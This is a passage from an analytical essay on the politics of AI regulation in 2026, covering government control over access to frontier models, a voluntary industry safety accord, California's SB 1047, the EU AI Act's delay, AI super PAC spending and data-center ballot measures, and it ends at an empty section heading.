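This is better than the $400 million loss under the statute if q is above about 53 percent. A well-connected developer may therefore prefer an official's discretion to a clear law, while a developer with even odds should want the law. Both rivals can believe they have a better than even chance, though at most one of them does. They may also forget that a friendly administration can lose the next election.

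### The "Chokepoint State"

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published in June 2026, applies similar reasoning to the Trump administration. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others cannot easily avoid, such as a payment system that most banks use. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the idea to explain how powerful states cut their opponents off from money or information. The essay extends it to a government's dealings with its own companies, in five steps:

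1. The administration prefers broad discretion, and avoids ordinary rulemaking and judicial review as far as it can.
2. Where it lacks the power to compel companies, it makes alliances with those that have reasons of their own to cooperate.
3. Trump's voluntary June order could create a chokepoint, because officials help developers choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, and the order gives no criteria for the choice.
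4. The leading developers have committed billions of dollars to AI and want protection from anything that would erode their position. A partnership with the White House gives them official approval and some control over who else gets in.
5. As long as they are confident of their influence, they may therefore gain more from shaping an official's discretion than from comprehensive legislation.

If all this is right, a few companies and officials will write lasting rules for their own benefit, largely outside Congress and the normal regulatory process.

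The evidence for the first step is good, since both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without an open rulemaking. The evidence for the third step is weaker. The order's text would allow a model to remain available only to trusted partners indefinitely, but a developer that earns $400 million a month from the public has a strong reason to object, and the essay does not explain why it would accept that loss.

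The Just Security essay infers the companies' preferences partly from their muted reaction to the order. It also cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of trusted-partner status. That is sensible advice for a client who wants that status, but it doesn't show that the client would prefer to have no statute. An OpenAI executive told Politico at the time that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The essay responds that a mandatory system would entrench the same companies even further. This makes the broader argument hard to test, because discretion and legislation would both count as victories for the industry.

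The lobbying over the order also doesn't fit the theory well. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 "the AI industry's latest victory" in avoiding federal oversight. A company that hoped to use the review against its rivals would have had less reason to want a shorter one for everybody. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had expected companies to use their influence to weaken AI rules, as they appear to have done here.

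### Amazon's warning about Anthropic

The week after the June export controls on Anthropic, Axios reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic safety issues, and that its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing. The report doesn't name who at Amazon raised the concerns or establish that they led to the controls.

In the simplest version of the exchange, a company complains about a rival and officials take the rival's product off the market. Amazon has a motive to complain about Anthropic because it develops competing models, called Nova. But Amazon also stood to lose. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

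If an investor owns 15 percent of a developer and a 19-day withdrawal costs that developer $250 million in profit, the investor's share of the loss is $37.5 million, before any lost cloud fees. To make a net gain, the investor would have to earn more than that from its own models in those 19 days. Many customers who lost access to Claude would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google instead.

A wish for protection from a rival therefore explains Amazon's warning poorly. Concern about security explains it better, because a model that finds weaknesses in software could threaten the cloud systems that Amazon's business depends on. Amazon may also have wanted to avoid blame for selling a model it considered unsafe. It could still have had a commercial motive, since investors and the companies they invest in can disagree about matters such as prices and contracts.

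The episode is better evidence of unequal access. Amazon could take its concerns to a Cabinet member, which a small developer or independent researcher usually can't do. Before acting on such a warning, officials could ask government testers to check it and let the developer respond, so that they rely less on companies with money at stake.

### Who gets early access

A clearer example of a chokepoint appeared in July. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who got access to the two companies' new models. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The same piece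 says that the companies' partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

The White House had made a broader denial in June. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The denial and CNBC's report could both be true, since a company might be free to stay out of the programme but need approval for each partner once it has joined. Stronger evidence that the programme is voluntary would be a case in which a company gave access to a partner officials had rejected and faced no consequences, but no such case is public.

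A bank that gets a hacking model before criminals have anything similar can find and repair its weak points, while a competing bank without access stays exposed. If officials choose who gets early access, they can reward a friendly bank without spending public money. They may also have good reasons to choose, since they could know from secret intelligence that a potential recipient has links to a foreign government.

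The July reports, which rely on two anonymous sources, support the claim that officials had gained control over who could use Mythos. They do not show that officials used that control to help allies, because nobody outside the programme knows whom they approved or rejected. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and officials reportedly took over choosing the exceptions.

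The June order had also told agencies to design the framework for reviewing models "with AI developers", and Just Security expected the leading companies to shape it. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details shortly before officials were due to brief them in August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They may have given advice earlier, but their having to wait for a briefing suggests they did not write the rules. The other half of the prediction was more accurate, as companies left out of the briefing faced a hard choice about whether to join a programme whose terms they could not read.

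### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed a short agreement about AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

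Under the Accord, each company should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure someone fixes the problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

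The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its terms may one day become law.

The companies had no deadlines until December 3, when their representatives met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes weaker wording for the last commitment, under which companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31.

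The government has no new means of enforcing any of this. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026) finds a "giant loophole" in the arrangements for auditors in *Schellman CEO* and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, because an accounting firm that audits a public company in the United States must register with a federally supervised board, which inspects its work.

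If a company breaks a promise about its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deception, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affected the company's share price. Both remedies would punish the company for lying about its controls, not for having weak ones. The Illinois act, by contrast, requires a yearly independent audit.

The task force has close links to earlier disputes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members. The vice chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

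*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter in October and began 120 days of work. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which David Sacks had joined earlier in the year. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies must have their own standards in place, so the companies will have decided what counts as adequate control before the government finishes forming its own view.

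The Accord looks like an exchange between the administration and the industry as a whole. Companies promised safeguards and gave Trump a public success, while the administration left them to supervise themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

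But the Accord does not yet protect its signatories from rivals, because companies that did not sign have no duties under it. That could change if Congress turned standards written by six very rich companies into law for everyone. Anthropic's signature is harder to fit into the theory, because if the company signed to win favour, it got very little. It signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its designation as a supply-chain risk, and the designation stayed in force.

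### The bill for an AI Safety Board

At about the same time, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill in the Senate to create an AI Safety Board, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. Belmore (2026) reported on October 1, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner would keep trying. A board created by statute would have survived a change of president, and Congress could have given it powers that a voluntary agreement can't provide.

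Discretion survived and the legislation was blocked, as one would expect from the Chokepoint argument, but the timing of the two outcomes proves little. A single objection can stop a bill that the Senate takes up by unanimous consent, so the result does not show how a majority would have voted. Cruz has long opposed heavy regulation of AI and did not need a company's encouragement to object.

Separate bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Reuters had reported in mid-September that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the stall early on the morning of September 29, hours before the companies signed the Accord, so the signing cannot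 have caused it, although senators may have known that an agreement was coming.

The companies' statements suggest that not all of them wanted to stop at voluntary promises. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same in remarks quoted by The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Sacks was more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company risks little by publicly supporting legislation in general, so lobbying records on Warner's bill would be better evidence. If a company asked for mandatory testing in June and opposed a testing bill in September, that would strengthen the Chokepoint argument considerably.

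### Other explanations

The same headlines could have three other explanations. Officials may have been improvising under real security pressure, companies may have complied out of fear, or both sides may have cooperated honestly to reduce a danger. The explanations lead to different predictions about which companies will face restrictions.

| Explanation | Who faces restrictions | Who escapes them |
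|---|---|---|
| Exchange of favours | Developers out of favour, and newcomers without access to officials | Developers in favour, even if their models are just as dangerous |
| Improvisation | Whichever developer has the model that officials currently fear | Developers whose models are weaker or have not attracted attention |
| Fear | Developers that officials can easily hurt, which also restrict themselves | Developers with little to lose from official anger |
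| Honest cooperation | Every developer of a dangerous model, including the government's friends | Developers of models that pose little danger |

The June events were probably improvised rather than part of a planned exchange of favours, because officials slowed OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Axios described the administration's AI team as taking shape "on the fly". Sacks had stepped back, other advisers were leaving, and Bessent's dispute with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had deepened. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the controls on Anthropic undercut the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad.

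Improvised decisions can still involve favours. If officials decide each case without written rules, companies that can reach a Cabinet member have more chances to influence the result. The pattern Just Security describes could therefore develop without anyone planning it. Officials who began by reacting to a dangerous model might find control over access useful for other purposes and be slow to give it up.

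Fear is a good explanation for OpenAI's consent to a limited release in June, and it could also explain why Anthropic signed the Accord without getting the designation lifted. A frightened company may behave the same way towards officials as a favoured one, but it should welcome a statute that limits their discretion, whereas a favoured company would prefer to keep things as they are. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal legislation, which counts against the idea that they were comfortable insiders.

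The best evidence for honest cooperation comes from before the government stepped in, when Anthropic restricted Mythos at a cost to its sales. The Accord will provide more evidence, since a company that takes it seriously should hire a qualified auditor, give the auditor access to unreleased models and publish unfavourable findings, even though nobody can fine it for doing less. How officials react if a company misses the December 31 deadline will also be informative. If officials and companies are trading favours, officials will overlook a friend's failure and punish a critic for the same thing.

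No case so far allows a comparison between a company in favour and one out of favour with an equally dangerous model. xAI might eventually provide one, since the Justice Department has supported it in a legal fight over a state AI law. If xAI released a model with hacking abilities like Mythos's and officials let it launch without delay, the exchange explanation would become much more convincing. If they held it back on the same terms as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, security would be the better explanation. Outsiders could make that comparison only if the government published its test results and its reasons for each delay.

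## How AI rules, and attempts to block them, provoke opposition

Companies and officials can make deals most easily when few other people are paying attention. Once a policy threatens a group that can organise, that group may defeat it by hiring lobbyists, funding candidates or forcing a public vote. In 2024, the technology industry organised against California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law. Over the next two years, the industry's campaign against regulation also provoked opposition.

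### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether people expect the burdens to fall on a small group or the public, and likewise the benefits. Small groups organise more easily than the public, as Olson had argued, so Wilson expected a different kind of politics for each of the four combinations.

| | A small group pays | The public pays |
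|---|---|---|
| A small group benefits | Interest-group politics, such as a rule that AI companies must pay publishers for training data | Client politics, such as a tax break for data centers |
| The public benefits | Entrepreneurial politics, such as a safety law for frontier developers | Majoritarian politics, such as a tax-funded AI course in every school |

A frontier safety law is hard to pass because a few developers bear the cost, while everyone else gains a slightly lower chance of disaster. Nobody can point to a disaster the law prevented. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought such laws needed a "policy entrepreneur", a politician or campaigner who could rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

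Under a moratorium on state AI laws, governors and attorneys general lose power they value, and child-safety groups lose laws they spent years campaigning for. These opponents were already organised, which helps explain why the proposal lost 99–1 in the Senate despite its rich backers. In other respects a moratorium resembles client politics, since developers gain a great deal and each resident loses a little protection.

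Wilson's grid shows who is likely to fight a proposal. In *Countermobilization* (2023), Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, studies the opposition that policies provoke. He treats backlash as a normal result of active government that can arise without a demagogue. The risk is greatest when a policy takes something from a well-organised group or goes further than the public wants. Opponents then need allies in office, or a court or legislature willing to hear them.

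A classic case is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, in which Congress gave older Americans new health benefits and charged richer ones extra to pay for them. Many of those charged extra already had similar coverage. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the act the next year.

Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), examines why some reforms last. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it closed the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their networks around competition. Few companies wanted the old rules back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left Congress free to restore them, and lobbyists soon persuaded it to do so. By this reasoning, an AI law is most vulnerable before companies have spent much on complying with it. A developer that has hired a compliance team and published a safety framework gains less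 from repeal, and may prefer that its rivals face the same costs.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It required their developers to:

- write a safety protocol before training, protect the model from theft and build a way to shut it down completely;
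- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of them;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have owed $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

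OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as Wilson's grid would predict. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle risks to national security. But many opponents would never have had to comply with the bill. Startup founders worried that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm academic research and open-source software. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk.

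Wiener made concessions in August, dropping a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges for developers, and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The other large developers that had opposed the bill continued to oppose it.

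The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic tasks. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

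The reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models and ignores how people use them, but it lacks SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement, audits and percentage penalties. Perhaps Newsom thought a crude threshold did less damage when the duties attached to it were light, or perhaps his real objection was to the duties.

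When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, a prominent critic of the bill, and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a working group that would advise him on what to do instead. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of the group's report in March 2025, took comments on it, and avoided endorsing or opposing any particular bill. That made their principles easier for people on both sides of the SB 1047 fight to accept.

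### Europe's delay

A government can also retreat after a law has passed. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its requirements phased in over three years. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several technology laws, which would delay most high-risk rules until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026.

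The delay fits Patashnik's account, because the high-risk rules would have imposed costs on thousands of companies in many industries, and those companies objected before they had finished preparing to comply. Lobbying was one cause of the delay. Another was that the European bodies responsible for the technical standards had fallen behind, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing what counted as compliance. The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which fall on far fewer companies and had already taken effect in August 2025.

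### The super PACs

American companies could also respond to laws they disliked through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to Federal Election Commission filings (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

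Leading the Future would have had reason to exist without SB 1047. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the network closely follows the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections to fend off regulation. But Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* said that many of the network's backers "despised" Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, for that bill and SB 53.

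*The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) lists Meta among the early funders of pro-AI super PACs. Meta also set up its own committees for state elections, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million on them. Federal totals exclude spending on state races, so they understate what the industry spent to influence the legislatures that write most AI laws. Another group, Innovation Council Action, has ties to two of Trump's advisers, according to ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026).

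Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, and Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm for each party. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and employees of AI companies. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

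By November 6, FEC filings showed that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against federal candidates. Groups that favour lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million from another tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto spending at about $170 million, more than either total for AI.

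The industry's side spent less on candidates than its opponents did, although it had raised more than $100 million by June. It finished with just over $20 million, so roughly $50 million went to something other than supporting or opposing federal candidates. Staff and general advertising about AI would account for some of that. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by *The Intercept*, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First's disclosure is also incomplete because its nonprofit arm can generally keep donors' names private, though Anthropic chose to announce its gift.

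### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who helped write the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, which Newsday (2026) described as an angry response to the legislation. That attack prompted groups linked to Anthropic to step in, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *The Intercept* counted $21.3 million in spending on the race by the two networks, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries nationwide.

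Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 39 percent to 35 (City & State, 2026). Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have caused it. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen Lasher as his successor, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter AI laws could vote for either man. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result would not deter future candidates from taking up the issue.

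The race is also weak evidence that the other side's spending works, because Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and lost. The two campaigns may have offset each other, or neither may have had much effect. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first race in which the two AI camps had fought each other, so there was no similar race to compare it with.

A super PAC can deter legislators elsewhere even when it loses a race, and Bores had warned that the attacks on him would do so. There is little public evidence that they did. A month after the primary, Pritzker signed an Illinois act that goes further than New York's by requiring yearly audits. The deterrent effect could be larger than it looks, though, because bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce would not appear in the public record. Bores thought the money had mostly drawn more attention to AI,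 according to *The Intercept*.

### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the industry groups' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. As of a few days before the election, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could earn legislators' gratitude but was unlikely to change the result.

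| Group | What it wants | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won in safe seats |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | The Democrats it backed won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | To make industry money a liability | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make industry money a liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |

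Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where it reportedly spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Wiener, whom Public First supported, won Pelosi's former House seat. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

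The groups that opposed the industry cannot claim much credit for their targets' defeats. Most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. If a committee opposed six Republicans who each had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever the AI groups did, all six would lose 53 percent of the time if the races were independent. In practice the figure would be higher, because a national swing moves close races together.

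According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, which is not an AI group, spent only 3 percent of its $345 million backing winners. Its House counterpart, also not an AI group, spent 4 percent of its $222 million backing winners. The Republicans Leading the Future backed therefore did about as badly as those other groups backed. One Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, also lost. The wave against Republicans can't explain his loss, but one race is too few to show that the group's spending caused it.

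### How attempts to block rules helped their supporters

Efforts to stop regulation have given people a reason to organise in its favour. Public First appeared in November 2025, three months after Leading the Future launched, and its founders presented it as a counterweight. Sanders and Schneier (March 2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Trump's order against state AI laws had made the ideological lines on AI clearer, and they wanted more politicians to take a strong position.

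Campaigners also made an issue of the industry's spending. In June, Cooper (2026) reported in *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending* that the progressive group Demand Progress had created AI Money Watch, a tool that shows which politicians benefit from Leading the Future's money. According to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, assembled more than 50 groups to ask candidates to refuse Leading the Future's support. Patashnik's theory applies to these campaigns as well as to the industry's, because state AI laws had given people something to lose and the attempts to override those laws showed them who might take it away.

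The order of events does not prove that the attacks caused the response. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and wanted federal safety rules, so it might have funded a political group in 2026 anyway. Trade unions and consumer groups also had their own reasons to organise, since many of their members worried about losing work to AI before Leading the Future existed. The Bores race is the clearest case of one side reacting to the other, because Public First's money followed a specific attack on one candidate.

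### The votes on data centers

Opponents of AI had their clearest success with data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on whether or how companies could build them. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, limited how companies seeking tax breaks could build and operate there, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

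Wilson's grid helps explain why the fight over data centers went so differently from the one over SB 1047. A person who lives next to a data center may face noise, competition for water and a higher electricity bill. Neighbors share these problems, know one another and can vote on the permit. To support a frontier safety law, the same people would have to care about a small chance of a catastrophe somewhere else.

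The 40 victories show how strongly people felt in those places, but those places were not typical. Local measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already gathered signatures or persuaded a council, usually because someone has proposed to build nearby. A vote against a data center also does not reveal the voter's views on model testing, since a resident of Edgewater could use a chatbot every day and oppose any new safety law but still not want the data center.

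The votes did influence how politicians talked about AI. By one count that Merchant cites, Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races.

### What voters told pollsters

Two polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers together as a major or crucial influence on their choice. But AI came last, at 1 percent, on the Republican polling firm Cygnal's list of what drove people's votes. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that result in a webinar covered by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

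Both figures can be right because the questions differed. A voter rating one issue can call it a major factor and say the same about ten others, while a voter asked to name what drove their vote has to leave out nearly everything. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers and did not show which side the issue helped, so the 56 percent could include someone who voted for a Republican because a data center would bring jobs. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

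General attitudes are easier to measure than reasons for voting. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26 percent of voters have positive feelings about AI, 46 percent have negative ones, and the rest are neutral or unsure. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent said it made them more excited than concerned. Respondents could also say they were equally concerned and excited. Californians were more evenly divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 adults in the state, which Bommasani and colleagues cite. In that survey, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they don't establish how fast opinion changed.

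Small changes in a poll's wording can greatly change its results. In polling by David Shor from November 2025, seven large technology companies had an average net favourability of +34 when people rated them by name, but "Big Tech" scored −2, according to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*. A pollster can therefore make voters look angry with the industry by asking about Big Tech, or favourable towards it by asking about individual companies.

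Most people want AI rules but care more about other issues, a combination we would expect from Wilson's theory. Legislators can therefore usually ignore that preference with little political risk. That changes when a campaign connects AI to something people already vote on, such as electricity prices or jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said at the same webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was slipping out of their control.

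### Whether AI decided the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with some races unresolved. The law firm thought many factors drove the result but singled out AI as a newly prominent issue, because candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

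Hashim (2026), writing for the AI news site Transformer the morning after the election, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with WilmerHale's view, since candidates can talk about an issue constantly without changing many votes. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggested in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably affected the election through issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

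Other accounts gave AI a larger role. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers in particular. Neither the exit poll nor the ballot measures can show whether these accounts are right. A better test would compare the swing to Democrats in districts with a planned data center and in similar districts without one. If the swing was the same in both, data centers probably changed few votes for Congress. A similar comparison could test the effect of the anti-technology advertisements, but it would have to account for how campaigns choose where to run them.

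Hashim doubts that AI decided the election but thinks the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Democrats cannot pass it alone, because ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes and Trump would have to sign the bill. But with 55 or 56 seats they would need only four or five Republicans, and Hashim expects the defeat to make Republicans more willing to defy the president. Leading the Future's losses should also make members of Congress less afraid of it. For that to happen, legislators only need to believe that fighting the industry is safe, and many have an interest in encouraging that belief. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party should deliver them before 2028.

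The new majority could also provoke a backlash. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to disagree about AI because many different kinds of Democrats won. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

### Whether to ask for a strict law first

Safety advocates disagree about what SB 1047 achieved. Some think an ambitious bill makes the next one look moderate. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a frontier safety law that might have seemed extreme if nobody had proposed a stricter one. Others think the bill used up goodwill and convinced investors they needed to enter politics, so every later bill, however modest, faced opponents who were already organised and funded.

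Research on social movements gives the first group only limited support. In "Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions" (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. The moderate group gained support when the other used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the other only had a more radical agenda. A strict bill is at most a radical agenda, but the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people, and legislators bargaining over a bill might react differently.

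Early regulatory choices also tend to last. "Once a regulatory system gets entrenched, it's really hard to change it," David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, told ABC News. Advocates therefore have a reason to hold out for a strong law, since a weak one may stay weak. Their opponents have an equally good reason to fight hard at the start, which is the reaction more cautious advocates fear.

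In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht argues that timing matters more than either side admits. Public concern, industry money and election calendars affect AI policy at different speeds, so Leicht advises advocates to defend what they have in bad periods and push for more when conditions improve. Leicht recommends preparing for the period just after the 2026 midterms and getting a law passed before the next primaries begin.

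State laws offer some evidence for starting small. California required disclosure in 2025, and Illinois added audits to a similar law less than a year later. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended independent testing and an emergency shutdown power, resembling two provisions of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. Advocates of strict proposals can argue that SB 1047 spread those ideas, while more cautious advocates can argue that California returned to them only after passing a modest law. The July break-in at Hugging Face also gave the state a reason to strengthen its law that was unrelated to either strategy.

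## The arguments for and against a single national rule

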